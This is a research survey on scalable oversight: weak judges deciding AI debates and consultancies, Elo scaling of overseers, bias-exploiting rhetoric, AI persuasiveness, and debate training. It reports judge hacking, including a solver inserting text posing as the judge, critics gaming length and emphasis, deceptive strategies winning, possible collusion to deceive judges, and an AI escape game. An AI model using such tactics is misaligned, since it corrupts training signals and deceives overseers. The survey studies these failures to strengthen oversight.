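# Whether Weak Overseers of AI Systems May Refuse, Defer or Switch Procedures

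## What a weak overseer decides, and its options besides a verdict

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Developers train these systems by having a person, or a model that predicts the person's ratings, score their answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. When the rater can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one, training rewards answers that merely look good. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models), describe the goal as finding training procedures in which AI's own growing abilities help people give accurate feedback to superhuman systems. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, say this feedback should be as good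 as if the person understood every reason the AI had for its output and could reflect on it without limit.

An overseer is a human or AI that reviews an AI system's output and decides how to reward it or whether to use it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI writes a large, complex change to a company's software. Nobody has time to read all of it, so a second AI, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding AI traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The critic disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code from elsewhere), saying that the library behaves differently from how the trace assumes. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the company's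 servers run a different version from the documented one. A human judge can then look up the version number and decide which AI is right without understanding the whole change.

### Consultancy and debate

Consultancy is the simplest way to put an AI's arguments before a weaker judge. One AI, the consultant, argues for an answer, say that the code change is safe. The judge questions it for a fixed number of rounds and then has to answer. In experiments, researchers usually tell the consultant which answer to defend and make it the wrong one half the time. Kenton and colleagues explain this as a stand-in for the worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where the human cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI picks its own side. Their judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong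 one. This is a flaw in a training signal, but it is not surprising, since the judge's own questions are the only check on a false argument.

Debate adds an opponent. The original proposal is Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, and its game runs as follows:

1. Two AI systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer (they may give the same one).
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
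4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. One side's win is the other's loss, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

A debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses, and so does one who makes several good points but has a single flaw exposed. These rules seem harsh by the standards of human discussion, but they exist because the full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge will see only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, the path they choose is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game. Later experiments changed some details. Kenton and colleagues, for example, assigned the debaters opposite answers and gave them three rounds.

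### The theorem behind the hope

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy. They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

The proofs concern an idealised judge, an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Alone, the judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI may offer a piece of evidence *x* for the judge to check, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with *y*, the first debater wins only if some *x* survives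 every possible *y*, and the judge can settle harder questions still. When the number of alternating moves may grow polynomially, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, provided both debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A weak judge can settle a question it could not answer alone, such as how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and her opponent, Bob, points out which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. For a number of a hundred digits, the range shrinks to a single integer after about 333 splits. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then test whether that integer is prime.

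*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge's share can be smaller still. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge has to read, from the debate and the question together, grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This works by having Alice write out an entire computation and Bob point to one step that he says is wrong. For a computation of about a million elementary logical operations, the judge reads 20 bits to find the step and three more to check it.

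All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice has to know the prime counts, and Bob has to know which half is false. Real systems may not know these things, and an argument can contain a fatal flaw that neither side can find (an obfuscated argument). Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies, and later protocols such as prover-estimator debate are designed to work without the assumption of unlimited computing power. The judge in the theorem is also more dependable than a person, since it never misapplies its own rule. Irving and colleagues infer that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but they don't settle whether humans are above it.

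### Who is weaker than whom, and in what way

Debate is designed for a judge that is weaker than the parties, which are the AI systems arguing before it. A judge is outmatched when it is so much weaker than the parties that its verdicts are no longer reliably correct.

The debate method of Irving and colleagues also requires the debaters to be roughly equal, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Equality is easy to arrange if the same model plays both sides, but less certain if a company pairs its best coding model with a cheap critic to save money. A weak critic may never bring up the library version in the code example, even though the judge could look it up.

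The judge may be weak because it lacks information or because it lacks ability. If it has no access to the company's servers, for instance, a verified quotation can supply the missing information. But a judge that can't follow an argument about how two parts of the program interfere will still be unable to follow it after seeing every file.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from judges who know less than the debaters. In 2018 AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues used debaters that had more information than the judge, in place of debaters that reasoned better. Their judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who saw the whole image committed to rival answers and chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images.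 In later studies, the debaters had read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge had not. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains this design, known as sandwiching. Researchers cannot yet check a judge's verdicts on questions that no human can answer, so they test whether the procedure lets a non-expert match an expert whose answers they can check.

The results are weaker when the judge lacks ability rather than information. When Kenton and colleagues gave judge and debaters the same material and made the judge a less capable model, the judge did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) likewise concludes from the wider literature that debate has helped only where the debaters knew something the judge did not. Kenton's study doesn't settle the matter, because its models are long out of date and it didn't train the debaters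 to win. A weak model may also be a poor substitute for a careful human. Shah and colleagues point out that it can be so bad at reasoning about arguments that its verdicts are mostly noise. Still, the ability gap should widen as AI improves, and there is little evidence that debate bridges it.

### Refusal, deferral and switch

Suppose the dispute over the code change does not come down to a version number. The critic says that two parts of the program will corrupt each other's data under heavy load. The coder answers with forty steps of reasoning about timing, the critic disputes several of them, and the judge cannot follow the argument. The procedures described so far still require the judge to pick a winner, but it could have three other options.

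When the judge refuses, it gives no verdict, and the case ends undecided unless a rule provides otherwise. The default, which is the rule for undecided cases, then determines what happens to the code. If the company's default is not to ship unapproved code, a refusal keeps the change out just as a rejection would. But the coder has not lost the argument, which matters if verdicts are used in its training.

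Deferral means that the judge hands the decision to another overseer, such as the engineer who maintains that part of the program or a larger, more expensive model.

A judge that switches procedures keeps the case but changes the procedure for deciding it. It might require load tests of the program, start a new debate about one function, or dismiss the critic and question only the coder, which turns the debate into a consultancy. Asking an extra question that the rules already allow does not count as a switch.

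Refusal by the judge differs from a debater's plea of ignorance, which Irving and colleagues do propose allowing. A debater may claim that the question is too hard to settle, and wins if it defends that claim against an opponent who says otherwise. The judge still gives a verdict about the question, whereas a refusal reflects the judge's own limits. Irving and colleagues write of cases where debate fails that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous," and one of their remedies for weak human judges is to find out which questions those judges cannot judge with confidence.

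Shah and colleagues let some judges withhold a verdict but not others. They expect AI judges that are cheap to run to do most of the reviewing, and they want such a judge to ask for guidance when it is unsure. To do that, it needs to be well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The guidance comes from amplified oversight, their name for scalable oversight, which "must instead reliably produce an overall judgment". This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves open what the last overseer in the chain should do when it is outmatched too.

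### Training and deployment

A judge's verdict is used differently before and after release. During training it becomes a reward, and no code ships as a result. In the formal version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first debater receives a number between −1 and 1 based on the judge's decision, the second receives its negative, and training adjusts both to score better. After training, the debate need not take place, as Irving and colleagues note, because the coder can simply give its answer. If the judge gives no verdict during training, the reward is missing and the developer has to decide what to put in its place. If the developer drops the case, the debaters learn nothing from it. Giving both debaters zero isn't neutral, because a debater who expects to lose would prefer it.

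In deployment, a verdict permits or blocks an action, and the action waits until there is a verdict. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an auto mode in which a second model reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the company's server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action instead of running it unreviewed. The listed causes are mostly technical, such as a check that times out, so this default is meant more for failed reviews than for cases where the reviewer is unsure.

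The same product has a form of deferral. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that if the agent can make no progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the human user. The number of blocks triggers this handover, rather than any doubt the reviewer has. The user is also not clearly the stronger overseer. In Anthropic's own experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their approval prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automated reviewer caught 89%.

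Some plans use the same verdict to judge an AI agent's action and to train the agent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a company could safely use an AI agent for its own research. The company would continue to use debate to judge the agent's actions after release, and would keep retraining the agent on the results.

### Low stakes and high stakes

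That plan depends on the stakes being low. Buhl and colleagues use a definition in which a setting is low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage. More exactly, if ρ is the most damage a single decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions before the next retraining, then ρ*k* must be small compared with everything at stake. Retraining then corrects mistakes before they add up, so average accuracy is what matters.

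The risk from an agent's errors depends on how many it takes to cause real harm. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of its actions, independently each time, and takes 200 actions. It will make two errors on average. If real harm takes twenty errors, the risk is practically nil, but if one is enough, the chance of harm is about 87%. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a system that meant to cause harm would save its errors for when they would do the most harm. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat every error as though it had the worst possible result. They accept that their argument fails in high-stakes use, where retraining comes too late and good average behaviour does not rule out a rare disaster.

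An outmatched judge in low-stakes training can often guess without doing much harm. Random mistakes should cancel out over many cases, as the same paper notes, and only systematic ones teach the parties something false. In high-stakes deployment, a single wrong approval may do more harm than a great many refusals, provided the default is harmless, which it isn't always. Shah and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, where blocking the driving system is not enough because something still has to steer. They add that an AI planning to do harm later has a reason to make itself indispensable first, so that stopping it would itself be dangerous.

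## How verdicts fail when the parties are far more capable than the judge

A judge that has to decide every case will also decide the ones it doesn't understand. How often those verdicts are wrong should depend on how much more capable the parties are than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

### Rating overseers and the systems they oversee

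Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI system that tries to get past it. They had up to 14 language models play both roles in four such games, then gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. If the opponent is rated *D* points above the overseer, the overseer wins with probability

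*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games, one rated 200 points lower wins 24%, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

These ratings only measure skill at one game, so for general ability the researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They propose that skill depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model can't play the game at all and its rating stays flat. Above the minimum, the rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as anyone can, and then it goes flat again. They checked this on a simple game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Once a model has found the winning strategy, which is to leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16, more general ability doesn't help. The lower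 plateau matters more for an outmatched judge, because if a dispute is far beyond the judge, a slightly better judge will do no better.

In the debate game, two debaters defended opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge tried to pick the right one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges had higher ratings, but more capable debaters did not. Engels and colleagues expected this, because the debaters argue against each other, and a model that gets better at defending false answers also gets better at attacking them. They call the result promising, since it suggests that a good judge could cope with extremely persuasive debaters. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, BoolQ, more capable judges were hardly any better.

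The result depends on both debaters trying to win. According to the same paper, advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, and some answers may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. The experiment was also small, with 20 questions from each set.

### Chains of overseers

A large capability gap between the overseer and the AI it judges might be easier to cross in small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more points where oversight can fail.

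In the simplest case, one point of general ability is worth one point of skill to both sides. Let *G* be the total gap in general ability and *A* the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides are equally able. A chain of *n* equal steps then succeeds with probability

*P*(*n*) = (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*)/400))^(−*n*).

If the overseer faces a capability gap of 500 points and would have a 200-point advantage between equals, a single step succeeds 15% of the time. Two steps raise this to 18%, but three lower it to 16% and four to 14%. If both the gap and the advantage are 1,000 points, a single step succeeds half the time and a chain of six steps about 95% of the time. A chain can therefore help only when the procedure already favours the overseer between equals, and without that advantage extra steps lower the success rate.

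Engels and colleagues then applied the general version of this calculation to their four games, choosing the best number of links for each. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates are:

| Game | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game in which villagers look for a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
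| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the safest of the games, but a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin, whereas random players almost never win the others. At a gap of 400 points, the debate judge does barely better than chance. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the models in the study, all from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points of general ability. It also assumes that failures at different links are unrelated, and the researchers told the models to be deceptive but did not train them to be.

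A figure like 51.7% also measures only the number of errors, not whether they are systematic, although systematic errors cause most of the harm in training.

### What an opponent adds

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues gives some early evidence about the kind of error judges make. It used Gemini Pro 1.5 as debater or consultant, and equal or weaker models as judges, on nine sets of questions. When the researchers assigned the answers to be argued for, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set. As the researchers say, consultancy is fairly easy to beat, because the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time. Debate clearly improved on a judge answering alone only where the judge lacked information, and even there it did not beat a judge who had the whole text.

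Kenton and colleagues also let one debater choose its own answer. Judges followed this debater's choice less often than they followed a consultant who had chosen freely. They were slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. An opponent therefore seems to help mainly by making these judges less credulous than they were in open consultancy.

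In a newer experiment with human judges and much stronger debaters, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the exchange. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet the judges became more confident. Results for AI judges were mixed.

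These findings fit Kenton's, since the human judges lacked facts that the debaters could supply. The questions were hard because they were unfamiliar, and they didn't need long chains of reasoning. The judges were still wrong after more than 40% of debates, and the rules required them to give a verdict.

### Errors that a party can aim for

A judge's average accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it will do against a party that knows its weaknesses. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Suppose a judge assesses 99% of claims correctly, and a dishonest debater can build its case on any one of 300 claims. If the errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one, which is all the debater needs. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning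 through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) therefore hold that the judge must be reliable on every claim a hostile debater could steer towards. Carro's own experiment doesn't test this, because its debaters defended fixed statements.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and the limits of the judge's expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. A capable party could exploit both by moving the dispute to a subject the judge doesn't know and then appealing to one of the judge's biases.

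One theoretical answer is to design the rules to allow for the judge's errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to smaller questions of his choice, up to a fraction ε of all such questions, weighted by how likely each is to arise. If the judge errs no more often than that, Bob can correct every error that would have helped Alice. When both have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

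The drawback is that some true statements lose because the case for them rests on a few answers that Bob can overwrite. Nobody knows how to set ε for real people, as Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on the proposal. It is also unclear what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited, as it always is in practice.

### An experiment on cognitive biases

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric alone can sway human judges. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both AIs had the whole story and were told not to invent facts, while the judge had not read it. Each debater gave an account of the scene, then an argument, then a rebuttal.

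The researchers rewrote one debater's argument and rebuttal to exploit a particular bias and left the other debater's speeches alone. They did this for four biases:

- anchoring, the tendency to stick with whatever information came first;
- verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers;
- fallacy oversight, the tendency to miss errors of logic;
- pro-jargon bias, the tendency to take technical language for expertise.

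The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others, with two versions of each. With one unaltered debate per story, this gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The researchers tested the rewritten debates on six language models before showing them to people, and kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. This screening makes the manipulations stronger than ordinary bad rhetoric, but training would also favour rhetoric that works.

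Of the 400 people who took part online, the researchers excluded 31 for failing a check on the story or reading implausibly fast. The remaining 369 each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they identified the culprit. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant by itself because only a fraction of the judges saw each bias.

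Few judges noticed the manipulation. After the verdict, the researchers asked whether either side had seemed biased. Of those who had read a rewritten debate, 88 people (30%) identified the rewritten side, and 11% could name the type of bias. Those 88 had sided with the rewritten debater 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

The last comparison may not show that noticing a trick protects against it, because the question came after the verdict, and a judge who had just decided against a debater may have been readier to call that debater biased. The low rate of detection is the firmer finding. Most of these judges had no particular reason to doubt their verdict, so permission to withhold it would probably have changed little.

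Other results suggest that the judges were struggling even without the manipulation. They were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, on average little better than chance. Liu and colleagues treat the difference as an effect of speaking order, but the honest debater always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help, but nobody has tested this.

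The debaters in this study used biased rhetoric because their instructions required it, so the experiment does not show how often trained debaters would discover such tactics on their own.

### How persuasive AI already is

Current AI systems change people's minds in text conversations better than the best human arguers do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. It also beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. In another experiment, AI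 was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

Coaching the debaters with the same AI that had beaten them reduced the gap but did not close it. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and began almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the same pace and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Much of its advantage therefore comes from the amount of information it can produce. A word limit, which debate experiments often have anyway, would remove some of that advantage, but the judge would still face a party as persuasive as a world-class debater.

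The political conversations had no correct answers, so the study measures changes of opinion and can't show that AI makes judges less accurate. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent would argue the other side, so the results are more worrying for consultancy, which has no opponent. AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and a judge of superhuman systems will often know little about the issue being judged.

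### Errors a judge can sense and errors it cannot

A judge senses an error if it feels less sure in the cases where it is likely to be wrong. In the dispute over the code change, a careful engineer would probably feel less sure after forty steps of reasoning about timing, because they would notice that they could no longer follow the argument. An unsensed error feels the same as a correct verdict, so a right to refuse when unsure helps only with sensed errors.

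Suppose a judge that decided all of 100 cases would get 60 right and 40 wrong. Instead, it refuses whenever it feels unsure, which happens in 20 of the cases it would have got right. If it also feels unsure in 30 of the cases it would have got wrong, it gives 50 verdicts and 40 of them are right, so refusing raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%. But if it feels unsure in only five of the cases it would have got wrong, it gives 75 verdicts and 40 of them are right, so refusing lowers its accuracy to 53%.

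In Carro's debates, the most confident verdicts were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts, so the judges' confidence was somewhat informative. The consultancy judges, by contrast, grew more confident without becoming more accurate.

AI judges also make errors without noticing them. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that its judges reversed their verdicts under challenge while still giving high confidence, especially when the challenger invoked some authority. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a frontier model praised a bug in a program because the model shared the misunderstanding that caused the bug. When asked to solve the same task itself, it succeeded once in three attempts. A smaller, cheaper model succeeded all three times, and the bug did not fool it. A judge's general ability is therefore an unreliable guide to whether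 it is outmatched on a particular task.

A case can look cleaner to a judge that is outmatched. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined AI judges that look for solutions that reach the correct answer by a shortcut. On problems beyond their ability, the judges overlooked the shortcuts, so most of their remaining errors were misses. A judge that finds no fault has little reason to doubt its verdict, even if the fault was too hard for it to detect.

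Training can make this worse. If judges refuse to give a verdict whenever they feel doubt, false arguments can win only if they raise no doubt. Training then gives the parties a reason to look specifically for errors that judges won't notice.

Someone other than the judge can find some of these errors. Having the judge solve the task costs only pennies, but scoring its attempts requires a reliable way to check the answer, which is missing in the cases that matter most. Swapping the order of the two answers and asking for a new verdict requires no such check. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a small model changed its verdict after a swap 32% of the time and stronger ones 12% to 15% of the time. A changed verdict reveals an inconsistency that the judge may never have noticed, but swapping doesn't reveal errors that the judge makes in both orders.

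Several judges might disagree even when each is sure. Voudouris proposes juries for this reason, but warns that they help only if the jurors' errors are relatively unrelated, and that shared biases can make the group worse. AI judges' errors are closely related. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that in juries of copies of one small model, the correlation between jurors' errors was above 0.94, where 1 would mean they always err together. Mixing models from different developers did not make the errors independent.

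Working without reference texts, the panel in *JuryProbe* (2026) accepted false scientific claims in 44 of 190 cases, and the vote was unanimous in 21 of those. Checking every accepted claim against the abstract of a relevant paper cut the false acceptances to two. That remedy requires a text that settles the question, and there may be no such text for an argument about how two parts of a new program will behave under load.

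## Debates between unequal contestants

The main advantage of debate over consultancy is that an opponent can point out errors the judge would not have noticed, but only if the opponent is able to find and explain them. A weak critic may miss a fault in the code, or find it and still fail to convince the judge. Debate then protects the judge little more than consultancy would.

### What a gap in skill does to verdicts

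The Elo formula applies to two debaters as well as to an overseer and its opponent. A debater rated 200 points above its opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 76%. This calculation includes no advantage for being right. If there is none, the judge will be wrong about 76% of the time when the stronger debater defends the false answer.

Debate can only work if truth does help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured how much it helps by giving each debater two ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. Let *T* be the difference between these ratings, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for both debaters. If the dishonest debater is *D* points stronger than the honest one, the judge is right with probability

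1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *T*)/400)).

If the truth advantage is 200 points, the judge is right in 76% of debates between equals. Accuracy drops to 50% if the dishonest debater is 200 points stronger, and to 24% at 400 points. A gap in the honest debater's favour raises accuracy, but by less, because accuracy was already high. So if the stronger debater is honest half the time, average accuracy falls from 76% to 70% at a gap of 200 points and 60% at 400.

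Style alone can give one debater a small advantage. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, rewriting one side's speeches to exploit a bias moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. In an otherwise even contest, that is equivalent to about 60 Elo points.

### Modelling and measuring unequal debaters

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed debate as a mathematical game, mostly assuming that both debaters play perfectly. For unequal debaters, they suggested a simple model in which both run the same algorithm but one has a larger computing budget. In their example, both use Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to try out many possible continuations before choosing a move, and the stronger debater tries out more of them.

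They expected stronger debaters to win even from a position that favours the opponent. They thought a losing debater might complicate the dispute on purpose, as losing players sometimes do in Go. But they did not work out how much larger a debater's budget would have to be for it to win when arguing for a false answer. The model also leaves out other kinds of inequality, such as one debater knowing a fact that the other doesn't.

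In 2023, Anthropic published an update on debate experiments with Claude 2. Two debaters who had read a passage each wrote one argument, without seeing the other's, for a judge who had not read the passage. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the difference in Elo rating between the honest and the dishonest debater. Training the judge on questions with known answers made it noticeably less sensitive to this difference. The training also raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% when the debaters were equally matched, compared with about 67% for a judge who saw no arguments. These models are long out of date, and the training requires questions with known answers.

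Khan and colleagues used a similar reading test. They created debaters of different strengths by having a model write *N* arguments and submit the most persuasive (best-of-*N* selection). In a tournament among 20 such debaters, models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other, stronger pairs led to more accurate verdicts. With the best debaters, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. By the formula above, these results correspond to truth advantages of roughly 200 and 350 points.

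The finding is encouraging, but it concerns raising the skill of both debaters together. When the researchers made a lone consultant more persuasive, judges became less accurate. A strong debater facing a weak one falls somewhere between these cases. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) predicts that better debaters will lead to better verdicts as long as their ability to refute keeps up with their general skill at arguing.

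The link between debating skill and accurate verdicts may also weaken as debaters improve. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, evolved written debating strategies over 20 generations by keeping those that won most often. The strategies' Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the accuracy of verdicts. In the last two generations of one run, however, strategies based on deception overtook those based on rational argument.

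### Training a solver against a critic

The best evidence on how training changes the balance comes from a more recent paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts supply the rewards. Reward hacking means earning high rewards without doing the task well, which here amounts to judge hacking.

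The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems that the researchers had set aside for testing. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers compared three procedures:

- **A:** The solver writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
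- **AB:** A critic reads the solution and replies to it before the judge decides.
- **ABA:** The solver also answers the critic before the judge decides.

In each case the judge voted eight times. The solver's reward *r* was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so each could gain only at the other's expense. If six votes went to the solver, it got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver with rewards based on the true answers, which the other runs used only for measurement.

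To detect judge hacking, they tracked how closely the verdicts matched the truth. Let *TP* be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the correct answers it rejects. The measure they used, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

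This measure equals 1 for a perfect judge and is around 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a judge who accepts nearly every answer looks accurate whenever most answers are correct.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not learn to insert such comments, the judge's correlation with the truth held up for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

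| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (AB) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63), or 45%, of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. That percentage is imprecise because the gap is under five points and the figure for true answers comes from a single run. It matters more in practice that accuracy held up as training continued, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot stop training at the right moment.

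### How the critic came to dominate

The solver and critic were the same model, so neither had more general ability, but the contest was still uneven. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic's replies grew longer, the judge favoured long replies, and the critic won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the solver's accuracy collapsed. They attribute the imbalance to the order of play, because the critic sees the solution and can tailor its attack, while the solver has to write something that will withstand any attack. When the critic wins whether or not the solution is correct, correct and incorrect solutions earn about the same reward, so training does not favour correct ones.

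To fix this, Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. The limits restored the balance, although at 150 words the critic began using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated again. The researchers think debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless something restrains the players.

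Instructions alone did not keep the critic fair. One version included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did so. By the end it hardly ever did, because confirming a solution reduced its reward.

Under a word limit, the critic may lack the space to explain a subtle error, and the judge may then let it pass. This experiment showed no sign of that problem, since the three limits led to similar peak accuracy. But it used competition problems with a single final answer, where the critic can often state the decisive mistake in a sentence or two. Explaining a fault that arises from how two parts of a program interact could take well over 150 words.

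Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very concerned about a critic that exaggerates or even lies, because only the solver's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. Their position is reasonable if the debate only supplies rewards, but much less so if a company also relies on the judge's verdict to approve or block a real action. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would still like the critic to use fewer tricks, because the limits needed to contain them may also suppress some substantive criticism.

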